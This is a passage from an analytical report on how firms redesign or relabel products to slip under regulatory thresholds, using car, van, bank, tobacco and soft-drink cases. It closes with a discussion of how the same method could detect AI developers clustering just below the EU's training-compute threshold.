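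Automakers have nevertheless welcomed the direction of the overhaul. John Bozzella, who heads the trade group to which Hyundai and Kia belong, said the industry needed balanced and achievable standards and long-term stability. He was reacting to a package that narrows the truck category but also lowers the overall requirement so much that a company can easily accept the change. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) gives the industry-wide average for model year 2031 as 34.9 miles per gallon, down from 50.4 under the earlier rules.

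Hyundai's most obvious response, in 송's analysis, is to sell more hybrids, which would raise its car fleet's average fuel economy without changing the types of vehicle it sells. The company will also have to watch each model's specifications. Under the new tests, a maker could shorten or raise the front bumper on one version of a crossover, perhaps sold as an "adventure" model, to reach a 28-degree approach angle. It could also make stronger cooling and a tow hitch standard, so that a version with a towing capacity just short of 5,500 pounds passes that threshold. Makers would be more tempted to change towing capacity because it counts for more in the score. These are predictions, and the vehicles that could confirm them will not go on sale for several years.

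### How much the definition caused

NHTSA had a stake in arguing that past rules distorted vehicle design, because that would be a reason to loosen them, which was the administration's aim. The US Department of Transportation's *President Trump & Transportation Secretary Duffy Finalize “Freedom Means Affordable Cars” Initiative* promotes the final rule as a $1,300 saving on the average new vehicle and calls the previous policy an illegal mandate for electric vehicles. But the agency could have loosened the standards without changing the definition. Narrowing the truck category makes compliance harder for companies like Hyundai, at least on paper, so NHTSA's criticism of the definition was not simply a favour to the industry.

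Buyers' tastes are a bigger problem for the causal claim. Many people want a high seat, a tall boot and four-wheel drive for snow. Europe's carbon dioxide standards for cars have no separate, easier category for sport utility vehicles, yet these vehicles have grown to more than half of new car sales there. The comparison with Europe is imperfect, because for years the EU gave somewhat looser targets to makers of heavier cars, but it suggests that much of the American shift to taller vehicles would have happened without the light-truck definition.

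The definition probably influenced details more than the overall trend. It plausibly determined whether a floor was flat, whether a third row was standard, or whether a crossover had 19 or 20 cm of clearance, because such changes cost little and brought a definite legal benefit.

The removal of fines in July 2025 provides a partial test, because it cut the $360 in the earlier calculation to zero. In February 2026, EPA's final rule *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) removed another incentive by ending the agency's greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had used the same division between cars and trucks. If the definition was keeping clearances high, the next generation of crossovers should sit a little lower and fewer should have a standard third row, but little should change if buyers wanted these features.

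The result will take years to appear, because a vehicle's basic design usually stays on sale for several model years. It will also be hard to interpret. Petrol cost close to $4.50 a gallon when NPR reported on the final rule, which gives buyers a separate reason to prefer lower and lighter vehicles. NPR also pointed out that a future administration could change the rules again, so companies may keep designing for the truck test in case fines return.

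### European quadricycles

European law sets lighter requirements for light quadricycles, a category of very small four-wheeled vehicles, than for cars. A light quadricycle may have at most two seats, a top speed of 45 km/h and a mass of 425 kg without its batteries. Motor power may not exceed 4 kW for an open vehicle and 6 kW for an enclosed one. It does not have to pass the crash tests required of cars, and its driver needs only a moped licence, which France issues from age 14.

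Citroën's electric Ami, launched in 2020, has two seats, a 6 kW motor and a top speed of 45 km/h, each the maximum its EU category allows. An electric motor could go faster, and drivers on busy roads would often like a little more speed. The Ami weighs about 485 kg with its battery, which is allowed because the legal mass excludes the battery. A manufacturer can therefore fit a heavier battery and stay in the category, as long as the rest of the vehicle is light enough.

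Renault's Twizy provides the comparison that was missing for the Outback. Renault launched this narrow electric two-seater in 2012 in two versions with the same body. One had a 4 kW motor and a top speed of 45 km/h, matching the limits for a light quadricycle at the time. The other had a 13 kW motor and could reach 80 km/h, which put it in the heavy quadricycle category, where the power limit was 15 kW. The faster version shows roughly what Renault would build without the lower limits, and the two versions differ mainly in the features that define the legal categories. An AI developer that trained two versions of a model, one on each side of a compute threshold, would leave similar evidence.

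The Ami and the slower Twizy serve the purpose of the quadricycle category, so they are not cases of avoision. Lawmakers created the category to allow light, slow vehicles under simpler rules, and the makers built such vehicles. The limits on speed and mass also reduce the harm a quadricycle can do to others, but its own occupants have less protection in a crash than people in the much heavier cars around them.

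These limits could create the kind of market gap that Gillitzer and colleagues describe. A vehicle slightly too heavy or powerful to be a heavy quadricycle counts as a car and must meet all the requirements for cars. Few companies have a reason to build one, since they could instead build a proper small car, whose higher price would help cover the cost of compliance.

### Vans at 3.5 tonnes

The main European dividing line for goods vehicles is a maximum mass of 3.5 tonnes. Up to that limit the vehicle is a van, and a person with an ordinary car licence can drive it. Above it the driver generally needs a lorry licence, and the vehicle needs a speed limiter and usually a tachograph, which records driving time.

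The mass limit applies to the vehicle's maximum permitted weight when loaded, which the maker declares. Makers sell large vans in versions rated at exactly 3,500 kg alongside similar versions with higher ratings. The higher-rated versions may have stronger springs or axles, but a maker can also give a sturdy van a lower rating than its parts would allow. This is close to relabelling, but if drivers obey the lower rating, it reduces the load they are allowed to carry.

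Electric vans can carry less under the weight limit because their batteries are heavy. Suppose a diesel van weighs 2,200 kg empty and can carry 1,300 kg under a 3,500 kg rating. An electric version that weighs 400 kg more can carry only 900 kg, nearly a third less. A maker could fit a smaller battery to recover some of the payload, but that would shorten the van's range. The limit was written for another purpose, but it discourages electric vans, which other EU laws promote.

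In 2018 the EU responded by letting member states allow ordinary licence holders to drive goods vehicles of up to 4,250 kg if they run on alternative fuels. Ford later offered its electric E-Transit with a maximum mass of 4,250 kg. As with the 17.9-inch arrows, the exact figure suggests that the law shaped the design, since a designer considering only customers' needs could just as easily have chosen 4,100 or 4,400 kg.

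Legislators have also lowered a weight threshold. Some hauliers had used vans for long international journeys, partly because the rules on lorry drivers' hours did not apply to vans. Since July 2026 those rules have covered vans above 2.5 tonnes when they carry goods between EU countries for hire. A company could try to avoid the rules again by using smaller vans, but a van rated at 2.5 tonnes carries far less than one rated at 3.5, so the new threshold should be harder to get around than the old one.

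### A proposed category for small electric cars

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a category to the EU's car rules for small electric cars, defined as those up to 4.2 metres long. It would freeze many of the technical requirements for these cars for ten years, so that makers would not have to keep re-engineering cheap models. Each small electric car made in the EU would also count as 1.3 cars in the calculation of its maker's average carbon dioxide emissions. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before the category can take effect.

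The extra credit would create a notch at 4.2 metres, and some existing cars are just over it. Volvo's EX30 is about 4.23 metres long and Volkswagen's ID.3 about 4.26. Reshaping the bumpers might bring either one under the limit, with hardly any effect on price, weight or interior space. A company planning a new model could meet the limit even more easily, because it can set the length before paying for tooling.

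If cars do cluster at 4.2 metres, the law may not be the only cause. Several European makers already sold or planned electric cars between 4.0 and 4.2 metres when the Commission chose the number, and officials may have picked it to include them. Cars that were already that length would then be better evidence of how officials set the limit than of how makers responded to it. A model that was 4.23 metres long before the law and 4.19 after it would be stronger evidence of a response.

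## Statistical studies: products and firms that gather at a threshold

One car exactly at a legal threshold may be there by accident, but several hundred are harder to explain that way if fewer would be expected without the threshold. A bunching study estimates that expected number and compares it with the actual count.

### How a bunching study works

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, applied the method to Japan, where a car's fuel-economy target falls in steps as its weight rises. For most of the 2000s, a car just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, and a car of 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. A maker could therefore cut the lighter car's target by almost a fifth by making it slightly heavier.

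Ito and Sallee count the cars in every 10 kg band of weight, then fit a smooth curve (a polynomial) through the counts, leaving out the bands where the target drops. The curve estimates how many cars each band would hold if the target had no steps. In the band at 1,520 kg, it predicts about 104 cars, but there were about 389, an excess of 285.

Those 285 cars would otherwise have been lighter, so the counts below the line are too low, and so is a curve fitted to them. Ito and Sallee correct for this by raising the curve over the range the cars presumably left, until the curve and the data contain the same total number of cars. Raising the curve changes the excess, so they repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. The gap is the amount by which the actual counts fall below the corrected curve. They use it to estimate how far the cars moved, which averaged 115 kg at this step.

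In the Japanese data, Ito and Sallee found a slight shortage of cars spread over a weight step 250 kg wide, rather than the empty range just below the threshold that the simplest theory predicts. One likely reason is that some cars are easier to make heavier than others. Another is that the standard applied to a company's average, so a company that already met it comfortably had little reason to add weight to any of its cars.

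The weak point of the method is the curve, which must be estimated because nobody can observe the market without the legal threshold. A curve that is too flexible follows the distortion it is supposed to reveal, while one that is too stiff can make an ordinary hump in the data look like a response to the law. Ito and Sallee got similar results with simpler and more complicated curves. The excess they found was also so large compared with the prediction that moderate errors in the curve would not matter much.

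### Heavier cars in Japan

The data cover every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. Under the older schedule, the bands at the steps held from two to more than eight times as many ordinary cars as the curve predicted. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with more, narrower steps, and the clusters moved to the new lines, a shift that neither buyers' tastes nor engineering would explain.

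Ito and Sallee estimate that makers raised the weight of about 10 percent of models, by an average of 110 kg. They treat this as a lower bound because they assume that no car moved up by more than one step. They compare the outcome with a single fuel-economy standard for all weights rather than with no standard, and a single standard might itself have led makers to build lighter cars.

The added weight worked against the purpose of the law, since a heavier car burns more fuel. It also made the cars more dangerous to other people. Ito and Sallee combine their weight estimate with research on fatal crashes and put the harm at about $2,000 per altered car. If makers altered a tenth of the five million cars sold each year, the harm would total about $1 billion a year, or roughly a hundred extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's cars. They acknowledge that this figure is rough. It also treats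 a share of models as a share of sales, which would be wrong if the altered models sold unusually well or badly.

After 2009, the weight steps also determined whether buyers of a particular model received a subsidy of about $1,000, so the later clusters may be responses to the subsidy, the standard or both. The earlier clusters can only be responses to the standard.

### Tenths of a mile per gallon

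The US gas guzzler tax is a simpler case because it is based on fuel economy, which it is meant to improve. Since 1991, a car rated at 14.4 miles per gallon has owed $5,400 and a car rated at 14.5 has owed $4,500. The tax drops by similar steps at each rating ending in .5, up to 22.5, where it ends. If manufacturers were not aiming for the lower tax, ratings ending in .4 and .5 should be about equally common. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) reports 150 taxed models with ratings ending in .5 and 99 with ratings ending in .4 between 1991 and 2009. An imbalance that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

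They then looked for the same pattern where no tax could cause it. Cars too efficient to owe the tax showed no cluster of ratings ending in .5, and neither did light trucks, which are exempt. This check, often called a placebo test, rules out the testing procedure or some feature of engines as the cause of the cluster.

The tax authority's list includes only cars that owed the tax, so it leaves out the cars that got past the last step and paid nothing, whose makers had the most to gain. Sallee and Slemrod recovered these cars by rebuilding the ratings from the Environmental Protection Agency's test results. Of the cars within one mile per gallon of the 22.5 line, 82 percent were above it, compared with the 57 percent expected if the distribution were smooth. Crossing that line saved $1,000 a car and perhaps also spared the maker the embarrassment of a "gas guzzler" tax on the price sticker.

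Makers can achieve this with small changes fairly late in development, such as reprogramming the engine, using a slicker lubricant, changing the tyres or fitting panels under the car to smooth the airflow. Canada provides a test of how quickly they can do it. In March 2007, apparently to the industry's surprise, its government announced taxes and rebates that changed in steps with fuel consumption. The 2007 models were already on sale, and Sallee and Slemrod matched them with their 2008 versions. Among cars that had been close to a better bracket and whose rating changed, 26 ended up just inside the better bracket and only 3 just short of it.

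Products can gather at a threshold even when no money depends on it directly. American fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so a car that gets 29.5 miles per gallon on the highway is labeled 30, and one that gets 29.4 is labeled 29. Of 1,424 highway ratings next to a rounding point, 791 were on the side that rounds up, when about 712 would be expected. The effect was stronger among Chrysler, Ford and General Motors. The overall effect is smaller than that of the tax, but it comes only from what the makers thought buyers would notice.

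All of these changes save some fuel, as the government intended, but Slemrod's calculation for notched fuel-economy policies suggests that they cost more than the saving was worth.

Some makers seem to have moved vehicles out of the car category instead. In the mid-1980s, when the tax first reached cars rated in the low twenties in miles per gallon, those cars' market share fell sharply and the share of light trucks with the same fuel economy jumped. Sallee interprets this as makers designing vehicles to count as trucks. But the minivan was new and popular in those years, so the tax is probably only part of the explanation.

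### Banks just under $10 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to a new consumer protection regulator, a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments, and a yearly test of how they would fare in a severe recession. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), an article on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared roughly five years on either side of the Act, counting each bank once per quarter. Among observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 to 77 percent. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

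*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) used about 40,000 quarterly observations of banks from 2001 to 2019. Before the Dodd-Frank Act, there were 1.09 banks just above $10 billion in assets for every bank just below. Afterwards there were 0.42. The imbalance did not appear at $20 billion or $40 billion, which are also round numbers but have no legal meaning.

Alvero and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the cost of the rules, which they infer from how far banks move. In the worked example from the theory of notches, the inference ran the other way, from the size of the penalty to how far a product would move. They estimate that the largest bank willing to shrink would otherwise have had about $11 billion in assets, calculate how much profit it gives up by staying small, and infer that the rules must cost at least that much. This gives a cost of 0.41 percent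 of annual profits at the $10 billion line. Surveys and other estimates of the whole Act's cost, some of them from the industry, range from about 1 to 10 percent.

The lower figure is useful because a bank has a reason to exaggerate its costs in a survey but no reason to stay small to avoid a cost that does not exist. The figure relies on a model of what banks earn from growing, and on the assumption that bank sizes would otherwise follow a mathematical pattern called a power law. Assuming a different pattern gave similar results.

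Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, followed growth over time and found that banks clustered below the $10 billion threshold were mostly waiting to cross it, rather than no longer growing. Banks approaching the threshold took in deposits more slowly. They then crossed it quickly, usually by buying another bank, presumably to be large enough to absorb the new costs. Of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016.

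While banks held back from crossing the threshold, their investments grew more slowly and their return on assets fell. When they did buy other banks, they bought larger and riskier ones than before. Ballew and colleagues found no clear change in lending to small businesses. A company could not avoid the threshold by dividing itself into several smaller banks, because the law counts the assets of the whole group.

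Liberty Street Economics used the same method on larger banks but could not tell whether they clustered below the Act's $50 billion and $250 billion lines, because only a handful of banks were near them. Alvero and colleagues did find a smaller effect at $50 billion, using more years of data and a more elaborate model. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, report that this cluster shrank after regulators removed the $50 billion line.

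### Tobacco that changed its name

Some products change legal category without clustering at a threshold, because the legal test does not depend on where they fall on a scale. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has documented one example in a series of reports beginning in 2012. In April 2009, the federal tax on roll-your-own tobacco rose from about $1.10 a pound to $24.78, while the tax on pipe tobacco rose from the same level to only $2.83.

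Between January 2009 and September 2011, monthly sales of roll-your-own tobacco fell from about 2 million pounds to 315,000, while monthly sales of pipe tobacco rose from about 240,000 pounds to more than 3 million. GAO had only the totals from before and after the tax, with no smooth curve to compare them with, but the size and timing of the change make another cause unlikely. If the increase had come from pipe smokers, pipe smoking would have had to grow more than twelvefold in under three years.

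Federal law defines pipe tobacco partly by its packaging and labelling, so a company could move its tobacco into that category by changing the words on the bag. GAO reported little or no difference between much of the new pipe tobacco and the old roll-your-own. Combined sales of the two also rose, probably because loose tobacco taxed at the pipe rate was now much cheaper to smoke than cigarettes.

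Makers also shifted cigars into a lower-taxed category, but had to change the product slightly to do so. Cigars count as small if a thousand of them weigh no more than three pounds. After April 2009, the tax was about 5 cents on each small cigar and 52.75 percent of the maker's price, up to a limit, on each large one. On a cigar the maker sold for 5 cents, the tax was therefore about 5 cents if it was small and 2.6 cents if it was large. Monthly sales of small cigars fell from about 430 million to 60 million, and sales of large ones rose from 411 million to more than 1 billion. Cigar weights would presumably cluster just above the threshold, but sales totals cannot show this.

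GAO estimated the lost revenue at $615 million to $1.1 billion by September 2011, and $2.5 billion to $3.9 billion by September 2018. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how much of this tobacco people would have bought at the higher rate. For the same reason, multiplying the pounds sold by the difference in tax would not give the correct loss.

### Sugar in British soft drinks

The United Kingdom's government wanted its Soft Drinks Industry Levy to move products below the levy's sugar thresholds. When the levy began in April 2018, companies owed 24 pence a litre on drinks with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence on those with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing on those with less than 5 grams. The government had announced the levy two years earlier to give companies time to change their recipes.

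The UK's soft drinks levy was meant to get manufacturers to cut sugar, and many did so before they owed anything. Barr cut the sugar in Irn-Bru from about 10 grams per 100 ml to 4.7. The Treasury originally expected the levy to raise about £520 million in its first year, but later halved the forecast, largely because so many drinks would no longer be taxed.

Peter Scarborough and colleagues collected the sugar content of drinks from supermarket websites between 2015 and 2019 to measure the response. By February 2019, only about 15 percent of the drinks covered by the levy had more than 5 grams, about 34 percentage points lower than the trend before the announcement implied. Fruit juice and milk drinks, which were exempt, changed little, so a general move away from sugar does not explain the result. Official figures weighted by sales show that average sugar in drinks covered by the levy fell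 by nearly half between 2015 and 2020.

The two tax thresholds also affected how much sugar companies removed. A company that cut a drink from 10 grams to 8.5 saved no tax, and one that had reached 4.7 would save none by cutting further. Coca-Cola kept its original recipe above both thresholds and paid the tax. Pepsi did the same for five years, then cut its British recipe from about 11 grams to 4.55 in 2023.

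In November 2025 the government announced that from January 2028 it would lower the levy's 5 gram threshold to 4.5 and include sweetened milk drinks. Many recipes are just below 5 grams, so the change will show whether companies are still setting sugar content to stay under the threshold. If they are, drinks at 4.6 or 4.7 grams should drop below 4.5, as Japan's clusters moved in 2009. The health gain per drink would be small, and companies that redesigned a recipe to meet the old threshold will have to pay to redesign it again or start paying the levy.

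### Why the outcomes differed

In all of these cases, the makers took roughly the same approach of looking for the cheapest way to cross the threshold. The results differed because the cheapest way varied from case to case.

| Case | What the law measured | Main response | Effect on the law's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese cars | Weight, to set the fuel target | Heavier cars | Harmful |
| US gas guzzler tax | Fuel economy | Small technical changes | Slightly helpful, at a high cost |
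| US banks | Total assets | Slower growth, then mergers | Mostly delay |
| Loose tobacco | Appearance, packaging and labelling | New labels | Tax lost |
| Small cigars | Weight | Slightly heavier cigars | Tax lost |
| British soft drinks | Sugar | Less sugar | Largely met |

The levy depends on the sugar in a drink, so a company could not get below 5 grams by calling its product something else. Sugar was also the government's concern, so any honest way of meeting the test did some good. Sweeteners gave companies a fairly cheap way to meet it without losing most of their customers. Without sweeteners, more companies might have kept their recipes and paid the levy, as Coca-Cola did, and the levy would have worked mainly as a tax.

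Accurate measurement was not enough. Officials can weigh a cigar as easily as they can test a drink, but a slightly heavier cigar is no less harmful, so a precise threshold only let makers know exactly how much weight to add. Japan's weight steps had the same defect, and it was worse because the extra weight that qualified a car for an easier target also made it use more fuel and become more dangerous. The regulators used weight to avoid asking the impossible of large cars, but they seem to have given less thought to the possibility that makers would add weight in response.

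Training compute is more like weight than sugar, because arithmetic operations don't themselves harm anyone. The result resembles that of the soft drinks levy if a developer gets below a compute threshold by training a weaker model, and resembles the cigars if it gets the same capability with fewer counted operations.

### What a bunching test on AI models would need

The successful studies had many products to count. Suppose 40 AI models have training compute between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The band from 9 × 10^24 up to the EU's line at 10^25 would then hold about one model. If the law doubled that to two, the increase would be hard to distinguish from chance, which would produce two or more models almost a quarter of the time. A fourfold increase, about as strong as the Japanese effect at 1,520 kg, would be noticeable, because four or more models would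 appear by chance only about 1 or 2 percent of the time.

Even 40 may be too high, because developers often release several models built on one original training run. Those models don't reflect independent decisions about where to stop, so a researcher would have to count training runs, of which there are fewer.

Measurement is the more serious problem. Japanese officials recorded a car's weight to the nearest 10 kg, and the clusters were no wider than that. Many AI developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from model size, the amount of data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Suppose these estimates are typically off by a factor of two, and a developer deliberately stops at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate would then be above the 10^25 threshold about 47 percent of the time. Estimates for a real cluster just below the threshold would spread from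 perhaps 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, and nobody could tell the cluster from ordinary variation.

Banks have a mild version of this problem because their assets rise and fall with deposits and market prices, so they cannot stay at exactly $10 billion. Alvero and colleagues therefore had to allow in their model for a cluster that is spread out near the threshold. This works when the spread is small compared with how much banks change their size in response to the threshold. For AI models, the error in public estimates is probably larger than the change any developer would need to make.

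A bunching study also works best when the threshold stays fixed and the products around it don't change too fast. The gas guzzler tax kept the same steps for decades. The compute used for the largest models has grown several-fold a year, so many models soon exceed a threshold that only a few reached when legislators chose it. A drop in the number of models just under the threshold could mean that developers are avoiding it, or only that they have moved on to larger models. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many models of each size developers would have trained that year without the law.

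Better data would solve part of this. The most useful data would be developers' own counts of the operations in each training run, calculated the same way by every company and including those used for earlier or larger models that contributed to the result. The counts would have to cover models below the threshold as well as above it. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, but a list made only from those notices would have the same gap as the list of taxed cars, because it would omit every model kept below the threshold.

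A researcher would also want data on training runs from before the law, and a comparison where the law gives developers no reason to cluster. The comparison could be models trained only for markets outside the EU, if there are enough of them, or training runs near an arbitrary figure such as 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the EU's threshold is a round number, developers might stop near it out of habit. Counting runs near another round number that carries no legal duties would help to measure that effect.

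The Canadian study suggests that researchers could use fewer models if they followed the same product before and after the rule. For AI, they would compare the compute a developer had budgeted for a model before it knew about a threshold with the compute it eventually used. If several developers had planned runs of 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and all stopped at 9.8 × 10^24, even a small sample would be persuasive. However, the budgets are internal documents, and a developer might shorten a run for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or a model that had stopped improving.

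## Court and regulatory cases: imports, toys and banks that changed category

Internal documents of this kind sometimes become public when a company and a government go to court over a product's category. They can include records of engineering changes, contracts and market research from before the dispute began.

### Ford's disposable seats

The United States charges a 25 percent duty on imported vehicles for carrying goods, but only 2.5 percent on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". The duty on a van with a customs value of $15,000 would be $3,750 as a goods vehicle or $375 as a passenger vehicle, a difference far greater than the cost of a cheap rear seat.

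In 2009 Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van, from its factory in Turkey. The passenger and cargo versions both arrived with rear seats, but a contractor removed them from the cargo version before it left the port. According to the Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), the contractor also removed the rear seat belts, fixed a steel panel over the footwell, laid a cargo mat and, on some vans, replaced the side windows with solid panels. Removing a seat took less than a minute, and the seats were recycled or scrapped.

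The history of the rear seat is the best evidence of Ford's motive. The first cargo vans had a fairly normal one. During the 2010 model year, Ford removed the headrests and the fold-forward mechanism. A second version also omitted four of the seven wires in the seat back, a rubber pad that reduced noise, and the paint on the visible metal frame. Ford's engineers concluded that the changes to the fabric and wires did not affect compliance with safety standards, but the company never tested the seat on customers. It had little reason to, because before it built the vans in the case or had orders for them, it had signed a contract to have every rear seat removed. In a filing quoted in a U.S. government brief in *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2019), Ford described the purpose of the seat as obtaining "favorable tariff treatment".

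Yew and colleagues attribute this manoeuvre to Chrysler and combine it with the PT Cruiser story, but the vans in the court record were Ford's.

The U.S. Court of International Trade sided with Ford in 2017. Under a long-standing rule, customs officials must classify an article in its condition on arrival, and the vans arrived with rear seats, seat belts, child locks and carpeted footwells. In that court's view, what Ford did to the vans afterwards did not matter, and the company had engaged in legitimate tariff engineering, the practice of designing a product to qualify for a lower duty.

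The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, reversed the decision in June 2019. It kept the rule about condition on arrival but read "principally designed" as referring to intention, so Ford's decisions before importing the vans became relevant. The van's structure suggested passengers, since it shared a chassis with the Ford Focus and had windows in its sliding doors. But the fittings suggested cargo, because there were no vents, speakers or airbags behind the front seats, the rear floor was bare metal, and Ford had designed the rear seat to be temporary. The evidence about use pointed even more strongly to cargo. Ford's brochures offered the cargo van with two seats, and its market research had found that the Transit Connect had "little appeal as a personal use vehicle".

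The judges called the rear seats a "sham" but did not decide the government's separate argument that the seats were an unlawful disguise. Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019) points out that tariff engineering therefore remains lawful. A company can still design a real passenger van to qualify for the lower duty.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Ford's appeal in June 2020, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*. In March 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* states that the settlement also covers allegations that Ford under-declared the value of some vehicles, and that liability has not been determined. A Ford spokesperson said the company "strongly disagrees" with many of the department's characterizations, according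 to a Reuters report in The Financial Express' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

About $183.5 million of the total was for lost duties and the rest was penalties, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024). If $183.5 million was everything Ford had saved, the settlement cost it about twice the saving. A company that expected those terms would still save money on average if its chance of having to pay was below about one half. That calculation leaves out legal fees, which would reduce the gain, and the benefit of keeping the money for a decade or more, which would increase it.

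### Mutants and dolls

The American company Toy Biz imported plastic figures of Marvel Comics characters from China in 1994. Customs classified them as dolls, which carried a 12 percent duty. Toy Biz wanted them classified as toys representing "animals or non-human creatures", at 6.8 percent, which would have saved it $52,000 on every $1 million of figures. The U.S. Court of International Trade agreed with the company in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States* (2003).

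The doll category covered dolls "representing only human beings", a phrase that was new in the tariff schedule the United States adopted in 1989. The category in the old schedule was just "dolls", and the courts had classified G.I. Joe as a doll under it. The judge reasoned that representing a human being meant more than resembling one, because angels, robots and devils counted as non-human under the new schedule's official notes even when they looked mostly human.

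Wolverine was fairly easy to classify on this reading because he has claws growing out of his hands. Longshot was harder because he looks like a young man with long blond hair. The judge relied on the powers described on his packaging and on the fact that anyone familiar with the comics would know these characters as mutants.

Nothing in the decision suggests that Toy Biz changed a figure to get the lower duty. The company only argued about what the words meant. The Wolverine figure, for example, had claws because the character had them in the comics. Someone who knew only the two duty rates and the final classification might mistake this for another case of steering.

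The decision suggests that a toy maker might relabel a doll by giving it a non-human backstory, since backstory can help determine a figure's category. The judge anticipated this and wrote that a maker could not escape the doll category just by calling any toy non-human. Toy Biz had dropped its claim for several characters, including the Punisher and Peter Parker (Spider-Man without the costume). By the time of the ruling, the United States had stopped charging duty on toys, so makers no longer had this incentive to invent backstories.

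### The nonbank bank

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 kept banking separate from other business. A company that controlled what the Act defined as a bank came under Federal Reserve supervision, had to give up most of its other businesses, and faced restrictions on buying banks in other states.

The original definition was based on an institution's charter. *What is a bank?* (Di Clemente, 1983) describes how Congress narrowed it twice because it covered institutions that posed little danger. From 1966, a bank was an institution that accepted deposits "that the depositor has a legal right to withdraw on demand", which mostly meant checking accounts. In 1970, Congress added that it must also be in the business of making commercial loans, meaning loans to businesses. An institution that did only one of these was no longer a bank under the Act.

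Gulf and Western, a conglomerate, used this gap to buy Fidelity National Bank in California. Fidelity first disposed of all its commercial loans and promised not to make any more, but it kept its national bank charter and continued to offer checking accounts. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, allowed the purchase in August 1980. In March 1981 the Federal Reserve accepted that Fidelity was not a "bank" under the Act, because it now met only one of the two conditions. Gulf and Western could therefore keep its other businesses.

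Such institutions became known as nonbank banks. A furniture company and Dreyfus, a mutual fund manager, soon got permission for their own.

Existing banking groups saw a way to take deposits in other states, but at first few applied. Their officials told GAO they had expected the Federal Reserve to stop them. In March 1984 the Fed allowed U.S. Trust, a New York group, to take deposits through a Florida subsidiary that made no commercial loans. GAO's *Information on Nonbank Banks* (1986) counts 53 applications for national charters before April 1984 and 388 in the following fourteen months, 348 of them from banking groups. The two-activity test had not changed since 1970, but firms had become more confident that regulators would accept a literal reading of it.

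Of the 388 applications, 42 percent were to give up demand deposits. GAO had expected far more to give up commercial loans than demand deposits, since a banking group could easily make such loans through another subsidiary. One reason so many gave up demand deposits was the negotiable order of withdrawal (NOW) account, which works like a checking account except that the bank can require notice before a withdrawal. Banks hardly ever did so, but because they could, customers had no legal right to their money on demand. A bank could therefore give up demand deposits and still offer almost the same service.

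The planned institutions looked much like ordinary banks. One applicant gave up commercial loans but still planned to offer checking accounts, mortgages, car loans, credit cards, safe deposit boxes and Christmas Club accounts.

### What "and" does to a definition

Suppose the Act's restrictions cost a company 10 units, giving up commercial loans costs it 6, and giving up demand deposits costs it 5. If the Act defines a bank as a company that offers both, the company can avoid the restrictions by giving up demand deposits, which saves it 5 units. If offering either one were enough to make it a bank, it would have to give up both at a cost of 11, so it would accept the restrictions.

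When a definition joins its conditions with "and", leaving the category is only as hard as failing the easiest condition. If it joins them with "or", a product or company must fail every condition to leave, so the difficulty is roughly the sum. Adding another "and" condition can therefore never make leaving harder, and may make it easier. The NOW account also made one existing condition easier to fail, perhaps reducing the difficulty from 5 units to less than 1.

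A company that drops an activity to avoid a legal category may be able to move it to a sister company. One subsidiary can take deposits while another lends to businesses, so the group does everything a bank does without containing a "bank". The same is possible with any product whose parts work nearly as well apart as together, which may include some AI models. The Federal Reserve tried to make splitting less useful. According to Di Clemente, it insisted that a deposit-taking subsidiary not fund a sister company's commercial loans, except by paying dividends to the parent. It later limited shared administration too, and some banking groups told GAO that these limits might make a nonbank bank too expensive to run.

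Using "or" would have prevented the split, but it would also have brought back the savings banks and trust companies that Congress had deliberately excluded. "And" is a weakness only when firms want to leave a category, since it makes the category harder to enter. For example, a crossover must both have four-wheel drive and pass clearance tests to count as a truck.

### Three rulings on a "legal right"

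Wilshire Oil, an oil and gas producer, owned the Trust Company of New Jersey, which took demand deposits and made commercial loans. The Act gave Wilshire until the end of 1980 to give up one business or the other. The trust company's only change was to write to its depositors in November 1980 that it now reserved the right to require 14 days' notice of withdrawals, and that it had "no intention" of using this right.

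Wilshire admitted in court that the letter was meant to get outside the Act. In *Wilshire Oil Company of Texas v. Board of Governors* (1982), the Third Circuit held that the trust company was still a bank. The judges put Congress's purpose ahead of the literal wording and relied on a section of the Act that empowers the Federal Reserve to "prevent evasions".

Two years later another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, ruled the other way in *First Bancorporation v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1984). The case concerned Foothill Thrift, a Utah lender that offered both NOW accounts and commercial loans. The court said Utah law required Foothill to reserve a right to notice, and it saw no sign that Foothill was trying to evade the Act. It also found that the Federal Reserve had asked Congress in 1966 for the words "payable on demand", and that Congress had chosen "legal right"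 instead.

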